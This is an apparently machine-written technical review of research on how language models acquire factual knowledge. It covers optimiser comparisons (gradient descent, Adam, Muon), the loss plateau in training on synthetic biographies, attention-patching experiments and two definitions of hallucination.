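$$c_S M_S+c_R M_R,\qquad c_S=\frac{b_S/\sqrt R}{S-1+e^{x_S}},\qquad c_R=\frac{b_R/\sqrt S}{R-1+e^{x_R}}$$

$M_S$ links every subject to its answers, and $M_R$ links every relation to its answers. If subjects and relations start with the same strengths, $c_R$ is about √(*S*/*R*) times as large as $c_S$. With *S* = 64 subjects and *R* = 16 relations, the step for relations is about twice as large as the step for subjects.

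The matrices $M_S$ and $M_R$ act in perpendicular directions, and all their non-zero singular values are 1. The gradient therefore has 63 singular values equal to $c_S$ and 15 equal to $c_R$. Spectral flow replaces all 78 with 1, which turns the gradient into $M_S+M_R$. The write strengths $a_S$ and $a_R$ therefore grow at the same speed.

The key-query matrix works differently. Its gradient has only one non-zero singular value, because the head always reads from the end-of-sequence marker. Setting that value to 1 fixes the total length of the step, which subjects and relations have to share. If $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_R$ are the remaining errors of the subject and relation factors, the equations of Li and colleagues reduce to

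$$\big(\sqrt S\,\dot b_S\big)^2+\big(\sqrt R\,\dot b_R\big)^2=1,\qquad \frac{\sqrt S\,\dot b_S}{\sqrt R\,\dot b_R}=\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_R}$$

Early in training, both errors are close to 1, so $b_S\approx t/\sqrt{2S}$ and $b_R\approx t/\sqrt{2R}$. The write strengths are both about *t*. The extra scores for subjects and relations then come out the same:

$$x_S=\frac{a_Sb_S}{\sqrt R}\approx\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{2SR}}\approx\frac{a_Rb_R}{\sqrt S}=x_R$$

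The subject factor reaches one half when $x_S=\ln(S-1)$, at a time of about $(2SR)^{1/4}\sqrt{\ln(S-1)}$. For relations, *R* replaces *S* inside the logarithm. Both learning times are therefore roughly proportional to (*SR*)<sup>1/4</sup>, which holds by the theorem when *S* ≥ *R* ≥ 4 and the start is symmetric. The table gives the ratio of subject time to relation time under each flow, omitting the logarithms for gradient flow.

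| Subjects | Relations | Ratio, gradient flow | Ratio, spectral flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 330 | 2.5 |

These ratios are for an accuracy of one half. At higher accuracy the gap narrows further, because once the relations are ahead, most of the shared step goes to the subjects. In Li and colleagues' numerical solutions, the ratio stayed close to 1 for every size they tried.

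Spectral flow also slows down less near full accuracy. The slow finish of gradient flow takes a time roughly proportional to 1/δ for a target error δ. Spectral flow scales the small gradient back up, and the subject time becomes proportional to

$$(SR)^{1/4}\sqrt{\ln\big[(1/\delta-1)(S-1)\big]}$$

With 64 subjects, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% makes the slow final phase of gradient flow about eight times as long, but increases the total learning time of spectral flow by only 12%.

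### Why the result for Adam depends on the embeddings

Gradient flow and spectral flow give the same predictions for any set of orthogonal embeddings of length 1, but sign flow's predictions can change with the choice of embeddings. This is because sign flow uses the sign of each entry of the gradient, and those entries depend on the coordinates.

Suppose a frequent token and a rare one both need a stronger link to the same answer, and a gradient step would strengthen the frequent token's link by 3 and the rare token's by 1. If their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), that step adds (3, 1) to the matrix row for the answer. Keeping only the sign of each entry turns this into (1, 1), so both links grow equally.

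Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), turns the same change into (1.41, 2.83), whose sign is still (1, 1). This sign vector points along the frequent token's embedding, so the frequent token's link grows by 1.41 and the rare token's link doesn't grow. Plain gradient descent would change the links by 3 and 1, with or without the rotation.

Li and colleagues worked out the learning times for two kinds of embedding. One-hot embeddings have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Hadamard embeddings spread each token over all the coordinates of its group, with entries of equal size and varying sign. Subjects, relations and answers can each use either kind, which gives eight combinations.

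| Subjects | Relations | Answers | Subject time ÷ relation time | With *S* = 64, *R* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Either | One-hot | 1 | 1 |
| Hadamard | Hadamard | Hadamard | 1 | 1 |
| Hadamard | One-hot | Hadamard | √*R* | 4 |
| One-hot | One-hot | Hadamard | √(*R*/*S*) | 1/2 |
| One-hot | Hadamard | Hadamard | 1/√*S* | 1/8 |

Up to logarithmic factors, five combinations have no relation-only stage, one has a long one, and two reverse the order, with the model learning subjects first. These differences come partly from the key-query matrix. For the head to read subjects more strongly, its weights must move along the sum of all subject embeddings. With one-hot embeddings, this sum has a 1 in each of 64 coordinates, and sign flow moves all of them at full speed. With Hadamard embeddings, the entries cancel in every coordinate but one, so each subject's read strength grows only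 an eighth as fast.

The embeddings of a trained language model are neither one-hot nor Hadamard, and they change during training. The toy model therefore doesn't predict any particular order of learning for a language model trained with Adam.

### Frequent facts and rare facts

These results assume that all facts are equally frequent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, drop this assumption but simplify the task by making all embeddings orthogonal and treating each pair of subject and relation as a single input to one matrix. Because the pair is a single input, a relation-only stage cannot occur. If fact *j* makes up a share $p_j$ of the training data, its loss after *t* steps of size 1 is roughly $1/(p_jt)$ under gradient descent, so a fact that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under Muon without its running average,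 the loss of every fact falls at nearly the same exponential rate.

If this carried over to a full transformer, well-known and obscure people would leave the relation-only stage at about the same time under Muon, but at more widely spread times under gradient descent. A short plateau under Muon could then be easier to see in the average loss than a long one under gradient descent.

Adam's performance again depends on the coordinates. In a simulation with 100 facts in ten frequency groups, sign descent matched Muon when it took the signs in the coordinates of the facts, but nobody knows those coordinates for a real model. In ordinary coordinates, it failed to learn the rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that, for a single memory, Muon learns frequent and rare classes evenly with any embeddings, while Adam's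 errors can differ widely between classes, depending on the embeddings.

Wang and colleagues also tested which matrices benefit from Muon. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Key and query only | 3.89 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
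| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.57 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the matrices that can store facts. This fits the toy model, where Muon equalises the steps in the output-value matrix but only rescales the step in the key-query matrix. But the loss covers all the text, so the experiment doesn't show that better recall of facts caused the improvement.

### Three optimisers on invented biographies

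Li and colleagues trained the linear-attention head on small batches again, this time with Adam and Muon. The ratios of learning times again matched the theory, and only plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had the long slowdown near full accuracy.

Their most realistic test uses a Pythia model with 35 million weights and 8,192 invented people with six attributes each, for a total of 49,152 facts. The facts are presented as questions and answers, with four question templates per attribute for training and two for evaluation. The researchers trained the model with SGD, AdamW and Muon, and separated errors about the person from errors about the type of attribute.

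With all three optimisers (SGD, AdamW and Muon), the model made far fewer errors about the attribute type than about the person. Under SGD, errors about the person hardly fell until around step 10,000. They fell much earlier under Muon, and AdamW was in between. After step 30,000, the model's accuracy was similar under all three.

Muon therefore shortened the delay before this model learned subjects, but the two kinds of learning still did not happen at the same time. For 8,192 subjects and six relations, the toy formulas give a ratio of about 40 under gradient flow and 2.4 under spectral flow. These ratios are only rough, because the formulas apply when every fact has its own answer, and many of the invented people share a birthplace or an employer.

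### Small batches can restore the order

Gradient noise could explain part of the remaining gap. Spectral flow uses the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a batch. A batch of 128 questions can cover at most 128 of the 8,192 people. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that such noise can make Muon behave more like gradient descent.

The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose two gradients are 0.1 and 0.01. Without noise, taking the sign turns both into 1. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 comes on top, the sign is often wrong, and the average step is only 0.08 for the larger gradient and 0.008 for the smaller. The larger gradient again gets ten times the step. In general, for a gradient *a* that is small compared with the noise level σ,

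$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{sign}(a+\text{noise})]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{\sigma}$$

The same calculation applies to sign descent, so noise could also bring back a fixed order of learning under Adam.

Jacobs and Burkholz derive the effect for networks without nonlinearities. With two layers, their equations predict that stronger components of the data appear earlier, but not the pronounced delays they observed in small-batch training. Greater depth increases the separation. Their evidence from language models is weak. In a Llama model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the effective rank of the weights, a measure of their complexity, by at most 0.6%, and effective rank does not measure the order of learning. In the linear-attention experiments of Li and colleagues, batches of 128 did not restore a strong separation under Muon. It is still unknown whether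 noise affects how an ordinary language model learns facts.

### What a model can lose when it learns everything at once

Learning the strongest component first can also be useful, because it pushes a network towards simple solutions that many examples share. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested what happens without this ordering. They built a network with seven input domains and seven output domains joined by a common layer. Each input domain used its own code for the same four numbers, and the network had to map each number to the same target vector for every pair of domains. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs.

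The model trained with SGD learned the shared rule and solved the pairs it had not trained on. With a simplified Muon, the model reached an equally low training loss but memorised each training pair separately and failed on most of the rest. In another experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as steps of 2, but it did poorly on them when trained with Muon.

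*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports a related pattern for text with some corrupted sequences. Models trained with Muon began to memorise the corrupted sequences much earlier than those trained with AdamW or SGD and memorised more of them, but were less accurate on the clean sequences.

The toy factual task cannot reveal this kind of harm. Its facts are independent, so storing each one faster is better. Li and colleagues make the same point, and limit their claim to recall of facts from the training distribution. Biographies have some shared structure, since a model has to recognise that different questions ask for the same attribute. Final accuracies in the Pythia run were similar, so there is no sign that Muon damaged this ability, but six attributes with a few templates each are an easy test.

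### What the plateau under AdamW leaves unexplained

Zucchet and colleagues trained language models on biographies with AdamW, and the models showed a plateau before they learned individual facts. The gradient-flow proof alone cannot explain this plateau, because an idealised version of Adam can produce a long relation-only stage, no such stage, or the reverse order. The real embeddings might happen to favour relations, or batch noise might restore the influence of gradient size. The delay might also come from something the toy model leaves out, such as learning to combine the parts of a name.

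An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same model on the same biographies with AdamW and Muon while increasing the number of people, for example from 2,048 to 32,768. If gradient size determines the order, the ratio of subject time to relation time should grow at least fourfold over that range, and up to sixteenfold if the lists of possible answers stay fixed. Spectral flow predicts an increase of less than 20%, so a large increase under Muon would suggest noise or a cause outside the toy model.

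A second comparison would be to run AdamW in rotated coordinates, leaving everything else unchanged. If the plateau changed length, the embeddings would be part of the cause.

The Pythia run appears to be the closest published experiment. It compares the relevant optimisers and kind of data, but uses a single population size and no rotation. It shows that Muon shortens the delay, but doesn't explain why the delay occurs with AdamW.

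## The plateau in language models trained on synthetic biographies

Zucchet and colleagues observed the delay in their standard eight-layer model with 44 million weights. They trained it with AdamW for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 invented people, all equally frequent. Each step used 128 newly generated biographies, so the model saw about two million biographies, or about 32 for each person.

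### Three phases of learning

Five runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same curve for the attribute loss. It has three phases:

1. Very early in training, the loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline of 6.78 nats. By then, the model has learned how the values of each attribute are distributed. It completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with a city, but has no preference for Shanghai.
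2. The loss stays at the baseline, and the accuracy stays near zero. This is the plateau.
3. The loss falls below the baseline and the accuracy gradually rises, as the model learns which values belong to which person.

The plateau corresponds to the toy model's relation-only stage, because a model that ignored the attribute type would have a loss above the baseline.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same phases with other learning rates, with weight decay between 0.01 and 1, with batches of 32 to 512 biographies, and in larger models with 163 million and 400 million weights. The phases also appeared in Hawk, a recurrent model that reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a running summary. Hawk had no attention in this experiment, so the plateau does not require attention.

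Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) also found the plateau, using a different model and different biographies. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, they trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights on 100,000 invented people with five attributes each. They then had a checkpoint from the plateau and one from the end of training complete the same test sentences. The plateau checkpoint's answers to any one template were more alike, which suggests that it was responding to the template and not to the name.

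They also varied the number of biographies per person, and the plateau appeared every time. With one biography per person, the model eventually predicted the first token of a value correctly 96% of the time on its training text, but only 15% of the time in new wordings. This model had mostly memorised sentences, so a plateau can come before memorisation as well as before knowledge.

### Why linear growth does not settle the cause

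Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000 and found that the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The first concerns optimisation. The weights may be close to a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient almost vanishes, as in the toy model. The second is statistical. The model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the values belong to that person. Zucchet and colleagues take the nearly linear growth of the plateau's length with the number of people as support for the statistical explanation, because if the model needs to see each person a fixed number of times, twice as many people will require twice as many steps.

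However, the toy model also predicts linear growth, even though it has no shortage of sightings. Its equations use the exact average loss over all possible examples, so there is no sampling noise. For a fixed number of relations, the time Li and colleagues calculate for learning subjects under gradient flow is almost proportional to *S*, apart from logarithms, because each subject accounts for a smaller share of the average gradient as *S* grows. Going from 4,000 to 256,000 subjects makes this time about 64 times as long. Neither group makes this comparison, but their results imply that linear growth fits both explanations and does not distinguish between them.

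The comparison doesn't prove the optimisation explanation either, because the toy model makes no definite prediction for AdamW.

A simple count gives a further reason to doubt that the model lacked evidence. After 1,000 steps, it had trained on 128,000 biographies, an average of two for each of the 64,000 people. By chance, about 38,000 people would have appeared at least twice, each time with the same six values. An ideal observer who kept all the biographies would have noticed long before then that each person has a fixed set of values. Gradient descent cannot compare biographies this way, because it uses each one to make a small change to the weights and then discards it. The limit therefore seems to be how slowly training accumulates the evidence, which makes the statistical explanation hard to separate from the optimisation one.

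The Muon optimiser shortened the delay in Li and colleagues' biography experiment. This also suggests that the model did not simply need to see the facts more times, because a different optimiser should not have helped so much if it did.

Varying the batch size would be a more direct test. If the plateau ends after a fixed number of sightings, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps it lasts. If the exact average gradient determines its length, a larger batch at the same learning rate should make little difference. Zucchet and colleagues varied the batch size, but they report only that the three phases remained. They also tuned the learning rate for their runs, which complicates the comparison.

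Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frequency of individual tokens. The words of a template occur much more often than the parts of a name, so the model learns them first. This can explain the order of learning but not, by itself, the effect of population size. In Zucchet and colleagues' data, surnames come from a list of 1,000, so any one surname appears in roughly one biography in 1,000, whether the population is 4,000 or 256,000. As the population grows, each full name becomes rarer, and the number of people who share a surname rises from about four to about 256. A surname shared by 256 people is very little help in predicting where any of them was born, so the model has to identify the whole name before it can store a fact about the person.

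### How attention controls the error signal

Zucchet and colleagues propose a more specific cause for the delay. They base it on the three-stage account of recall in larger language models, in which a late attention layer carries the fact from the name to the position where the model predicts the value.

During training, information about errors travels backward along the same connections. The error occurs where the model predicts "Shanghai", but the model should store the fact in the feed-forward weights that process the name, several tokens earlier. Information about the error can reach those weights only through attention.

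For a single head, the formula for its output shows how strong this connection is. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at the last position. The gradient that arrives at an earlier token *i* is then

$$\alpha_i\Big[W_{OV}^\top g+\big(g^\top W_{OV}(x_i-\bar x)\big)\,W_{KQ}\,x_T\Big]$$

where $\bar x$ is the attention-weighted average of the token vectors. The left term inside the brackets comes from the content that the head passes on, and the right term comes from the effect of token *i* on the attention weights. Both are multiplied by $\alpha_i$, the attention that the token receives. If attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the last token of the name therefore gets one hundredth of the signal it would get with full attention, and unrelated tokens get most of the rest.

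Attention and the feed-forward weights therefore have to develop together, like the read and write weights of the toy model. In a recurrent model, the running summary replaces attention, and the error reaches the name only if the summary preserves information about it. Zucchet and colleagues see the plateau in Hawk as evidence that their explanation extends to recurrent models, although the other explanations could account for it too.

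### Training with borrowed attention patterns

If poor attention causes the delay, a model that has good attention patterns from the start should learn faster. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model in the normal way and saved checkpoints after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights as the reference model.
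3. For every training text, they ran one of the saved checkpoints on the same text. At each layer, they replaced the new model's attention weights with those of the checkpoint.
4. They trained the new model's other weights as usual. The checkpoint itself stayed frozen.

The new model therefore had to learn what information to store and what to pass on, but not which tokens to attend to.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints were generally better for learning, and most of the improvement occurred during the reference model's plateau. The attention patterns therefore change in ways that help later learning even while the loss curve is flat.

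Very early checkpoints were an exception, as patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were significantly worse than those of an untrained model. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the short first phase, in which the model learns which values go with which type of attribute. The words that identify the attribute are useful for this, so attention moves towards them and away from the name, which temporarily makes the subject harder to learn. An untrained model spreads its attention fairly evenly, so some of it falls on the name.

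In the toy model, by contrast, relations and subjects develop independently. One likely reason is that linear attention has no softmax. A softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

Direct measurements of attention support this explanation. At the position where the model predicts the first token of a value, attention to the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues looked at this position because later tokens are easier to predict. Given the first part of a university's name, for example, a model can often complete the rest without knowing anything about the person.

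The measurements also suggest that the plateau is not caused by difficulty in learning to combine the parts of a name, at least as far as the required attention is concerned. In the first layer, attention from the last token of a name to its other tokens appeared within a few hundred steps, well before the plateau ended. This early learning may be specific to the data, however, since Zucchet and colleagues suspect that combining the name also helps the model predict which template comes next.

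They list several limits of the measurements. High attention to a token has no effect if the value vector the head reads from it is zero, and the attention analysis doesn't test for this. The analysis is also purely correlational and relies on a simplified picture of how the network recalls a fact. The patching experiment is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence. But because it replaces all the attention patterns at once, it shows that patterns formed during the plateau speed up learning without showing which ones are responsible.

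Another possible problem is that the reference model was trained on the same people. After the plateau, it has learned many of the facts, so its attention patterns could in principle carry hints about the values. Using a reference model trained on other people would rule this out. Another experiment by Zucchet and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that the patterns are useful beyond the people they were learned on. Its reference model learned eight groups of people one after another, and good attention patterns formed early, while it was training on only a small part of the population.

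Patching also does not rule out the statistical explanation. The patched-in patterns come from a trained reference model, so they already reflect however many examples that model needed to learn that names matter. The experiment shows what the model being trained is missing during the plateau, but not why acquiring it takes so long.

### A smaller model of the same delay

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) examines why models take time to learn which tokens to attend to. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the biography experiments. The team calls attention sparse when it concentrates on a few tokens, and studies it in a task without facts or language.

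Each input is a sequence of *T* random vectors with *d* coordinates. The correct output is $W^*x_T$, where $x_T$ is the last vector and $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The network has one attention score for each position and one weight matrix *W*, so it must learn to attend to the last position and to reproduce $W^*$. The loss is the mean squared error.

All scores and weights start at zero. Two numbers are then enough to describe training: *w*, which measures how far *W* has moved towards $W^*$, and Δ*a*, the amount by which the score of the last position exceeds the others. For long sequences and large *d*, their early growth under gradient flow is approximately

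$$\dot w=\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \dot{\Delta a}=\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

At the start, *w* is zero, so attention receives no signal at all. The weight matrix receives a small one, because even uniform attention puts 1/*T* of the weight on the right position. As *w* grows, attention begins to move, and this in turn speeds up the growth of *w*. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is about

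$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\big(2\varepsilon\,T\sqrt d\big)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the plateau lasts twice as long when the sequence length doubles or the dimension quadruples. Simulations of the full equations matched this scaling almost exactly. The equations again use the exact average loss, so this plateau is due to optimisation alone. When the researchers relaxed several assumptions and trained the same network on random batches of 32 examples, the curves stayed close to the theory.

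In this model, the weights start learning before attention does, whereas Zucchet and colleagues conclude from the biographies that attention develops before the feed-forward layers store the facts. The two results are compatible if a small amount of learning in the weights is enough to start changing attention. This early learning would not be visible in the loss on the biographies, which falls noticeably only when the stored facts are strong enough to change the predictions. The three-step proof for a one-layer network with overlapping embeddings has the same order.

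To test the theory in ordinary transformers, the researchers placed the relevant vector at a random position and marked it with an extra coordinate. The loss again plateaued and then fell suddenly. The plateau's length followed a power law in *T* and *d*, but the exponents changed with the network and the optimiser.

| Network and training | Exponent for sequence length | Exponent for dimension |
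|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |

Adam shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100 in the hardest cases. The dimension is the closest counterpart to the number of people, since it determines how many independent associations the weight matrix must learn. The exponent relating plateau length to dimension varies from about one half to nearly one and a half, even though the delay has the same basic cause in every row. The plateau's nearly linear growth with the number of people in the biographies is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

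### What repetition changes

Repetition shortens the plateau in this task. If the relevant vector appears *c* times in a sequence, uniform attention gives it *c* times the weight, and the plateau becomes *c* times shorter, apart from the logarithm. The biographies have this repetition because every sentence gives the full name. Zucchet and colleagues expect that replacing the later mentions with pronouns would make little difference to their results. The toy model suggests the plateau might get longer, but neither paper tests this.

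The other kind of repetition is across examples. With probability *p*, the relevant vector is always the same special one, and otherwise it is random. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

For *d* = 256, repeating the special vector in 10% of the examples shortens the plateau by a factor of about 1.8, while repeating it in 1% has almost no effect. The network learns the right output for the repeated vector first. This moves attention to the right position, which also helps with all the other vectors. The gain therefore appears even in tests without any repeated vectors.

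The advantage is temporary because the network learns the other directions more slowly, as they appear less often. Transformers trained to look up a pair of tokens given earlier in the same sequence learned to do so up to twice as early with repetition across examples, and up to four times as early with repetition within a sequence. But too much repetition caused a further problem, because the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on normal sequences.

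### Unequal frequencies

Zucchet and colleagues ran a similar test with facts by making some people in the biographies more frequent than others. They drew the *i*-th person with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 0, everyone is equally frequent, and larger values concentrate the training text on fewer people. The table shows what this means for 64,000 people.

| Exponent α | Share of biographies about the most frequent 1% of people | How much rarer the least frequent person is than with equal frequencies |
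|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | No difference |
| 0.6 | 15% | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 33% | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 60% | 12 times |

With 16,000 training steps, exponents between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau for every population size. Larger exponents made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated the text.

After the plateau, the skew becomes a disadvantage, and equal frequencies are best. The researchers measured knowledge over the whole population, counting every person equally, so the people the model learns most slowly determine the final result. The exponent that gives the lowest final loss therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau takes up, and it was higher for larger populations and shorter runs.

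Making some people more frequent throughout training can hurt the model's recall of the rest. In one run, Zucchet and colleagues made 8,000 of 128,000 people eight times as frequent as the others. After 16,000 steps, the model recalled facts about these 8,000 people correctly and confidently, but its accuracy for the other 120,000 was only about 50%. Each of the 120,000 had appeared about 11 times, compared with 16 times under equal frequencies.

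### A warm-up on fewer people

Since different data works best during the plateau and the later phase, the researchers also changed the data during training. In their warm-up schedule, the model first trained on a subset of the people and then on everyone, with each person appearing equally often. They tried subsets of 2,000 to 32,000 people and several warm-up lengths.

The schedule gave better final results than a fixed skew, especially for large populations. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the best warm-up reached an attribute accuracy of 94.92%.

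To check whether learning fewer people well could explain such a high figure, Zucchet and colleagues trained a control model on only 83,000 people with equal frequencies. It reached 97.72% on those people, which converts to 63.26% over the full population of 128,000 if all the others are counted as unknown. The warm-up model therefore knew far more facts in total after the same number of steps.

This result tests the explanations better than the growth with population size does, because they differ on whether learning about some people should help a model learn about others. In the toy model of Nichani and colleagues, every subject has its own read and write weights. A warm-up on some subjects would teach the network those subjects sooner, but it would leave the weights of the others where they started and so would not shorten the time needed to learn them. A fixed skew would still make the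 average loss fall earlier, since the network would learn the frequent subjects first.

The biography model must have learned something during the warm-up that also helped with people it had not yet seen. Attention to names is the obvious candidate, because the same attention pattern can work for every person. The toy model in *The emergence of sparse attention* predicts this kind of transfer because all its inputs share a single set of attention scores. The statistical explanation can also account for the transfer if the model needs to discover a general rule that values belong to people, but the transfer is harder to explain if the model must discover this separately for each person.

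The transfer may partly depend on the two groups' names coming from the same lists. The people in the warm-up share first names, middle names and surnames with the rest of the population, so the model may learn to recognise those particular names instead of names in general. A warm-up on people whose names come from separate lists would test this.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because most of these comparisons used a single random seed and the researchers chose the best warm-up from a coarse grid. For 128,000 people, the results suggested that the best warm-up would be longer and use more people than any in the grid.

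## Two kinds of hallucination and when each appears

Two of the main papers on factual recall give different times for the start of hallucination because they define it differently, so their findings don't conflict. In the toy model of Nichani and colleagues, hallucination happens during the plateau, before the network has learned any individual fact. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, it starts when the plateau ends, as the network begins to acquire knowledge.

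Nichani and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean an answer that fits the relation but ignores the subject, such as a random country's capital when the model is asked for France's. Zucchet and colleagues use it to mean overconfidence about subjects that never appeared in training, such as a firm guess at an unfamiliar person's birthplace.

These behaviours differ in calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 1/8, one in eight should be correct. Relation-only answers can be perfectly calibrated, but overconfident answers are miscalibrated by definition.

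### Is a calibrated guess a hallucination?

If a relation has *D* equally likely answers and the model samples one of them, the reply is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*D*. This probability is 87.5% for eight capitals and 99.9% for the 800 birthplaces in the biographies. The model's probabilities are still accurate, because it gives each capital a probability of 1/8 and each is correct one time in eight.

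This can reasonably be called hallucination, because a user sees only the reply "Tokyo", worded just like a correct answer. The formal analysis by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also counts any plausible falsehood as hallucination, whatever probability the model gave it. Their opening example resembles a relation-only answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model had evidently learned what kind of answer the question required, but three replies cannot show whether its probabilities were calibrated.

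The argument against calling a relation-only model's errors hallucinations is that softmax gives every token some probability, so every model gives some probability to false answers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) therefore uses "hallucination" only for a falsehood that receives enough confidence to count as a fact. With a threshold of 50%, a relation-only model choosing among eight capitals would never hallucinate. A program could read the model's probabilities and reply "I don't know" instead of naming a capital. The error would then come from turning a spread-out prediction into a flat statement, not from the prediction itself.

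Relation-only answers can also be confident, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of them. If 90% of the people in the training data spoke English, a relation-only model would name English with 90% confidence for everyone. It would still be calibrated, but it would give a confident false answer for one person in ten. Calibration therefore distinguishes the two kinds of hallucination better than confidence does, because a relation-only model is calibrated whether or not the answers to a relation are evenly spread.

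### The test on 16,000 held-out people

Zucchet and colleagues tested their model throughout training on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The names of these people carry no information about their attributes. If *q* is the true distribution of values and $\hat p(\cdot\mid\text{name})$ is the model's prediction, the expected loss is therefore

$$H(q)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{name}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid\text{name})\big)\Big]$$

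The entropy *H*(*q*) is the no-knowledge baseline. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution and is zero only when the two are identical. Once a model has learned the general distribution, using an unfamiliar name to change its prediction can only raise this loss.

Loss can rise only slightly above the baseline even when a model puts a lot of probability on a random answer. For birthplace, the baseline is 6.68 nats. A model that puts 50% on one random city and spreads the rest evenly has an expected loss of 7.37. If it puts 99% on that city, the expected loss is 11.3.

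The loss on held-out people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data. This timing makes sense because the model can become overconfident about held-out people only once names affect its predictions.

The model was still less confident about unseen people than about known ones. For unseen people, its most likely token had a lower average probability, and its predictions had higher entropy, meaning they were more spread out. The difference between the groups is more informative than the absolute levels, because the averages include the later tokens of each value, which are easier to predict. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are detectable to some extent, but they describe the test as preliminary.

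### What an unseen subject adds to the scores

The toy model with orthogonal embeddings can't reproduce this rise. A subject that never occurs in training keeps its starting weights, and if those are 0.00001, it adds about one ten-billionth to the score of every answer. The prediction then depends on the relation alone. If all answers to a relation are equally common and receive equal scores, the loss on unseen subjects falls to ln *D* and stays there.

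Random embeddings change this, because an unseen subject overlaps slightly with every stored one. Consider an outer-product memory for a single relation, which stores each subject's answer with strength *b*:

$$W=b\sum_{s}u_{a(s)}\,e_s^\top$$

For an unseen subject with embedding $e_{\text{new}}$, the score of answer *a* receives a contribution from every stored subject that has this answer:

$$b\sum_{s:\,a(s)=a}e_s\cdot e_{\text{new}}$$

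About *S*/*D* subjects share each answer. Each overlap has a random sign and a typical size of 1/√*d*, so the typical size of the sum is

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{S}{D\,d}}$$

With 800 subjects, eight answers, 256 dimensions and a strength of 10, this comes to about 10 × √(100/256) = 6.25 nats. The calculation leaves out the overlaps between answer vectors, which add less. Since each answer gets its own random contribution, one of the eight is usually well ahead. Its average lead over the runner-up is 3.6 nats, and a lead of that size makes it about 35 times as probable. The expected loss is about 9 nats, compared with 2.08 for a calibrated guess.

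The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of subjects. The last column treats the eight contributions as independent normal variables and adds the stored strength of 10 to the right answer.

| Stored subjects | Typical crosstalk (nats) | Average lead of the top answer, unseen subject (nats) | How often the right answer wins, known subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.9 | practically always |
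| 200 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 800 | 6.25 | 3.6 | 59% |
| 3,200 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 32% |

These numbers illustrate plain outer-product weights and are not a prediction for a language model. With 800 subjects, such a memory already fails on many of the facts it stores. A memory trained with cross-entropy loss would do better, because crosstalk that hurts a known subject raises the training loss. But crosstalk for a subject outside the training data does not affect that loss, so training does not directly reduce it.

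A feed-forward layer could also reduce the effect. If it raises each overlap to the third power, the 6.25 nats shrink to about 0.1, ignoring the noise of a finite layer. But real names overlap more than random vectors. With 64,000 people and 1,000 surnames, a new person named from the same lists shares a surname with about 64 known people. If the network represents people with the same surname by similar vectors, a wide feed-forward layer could still be overconfident. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which known people influence a prediction about an unseen one.

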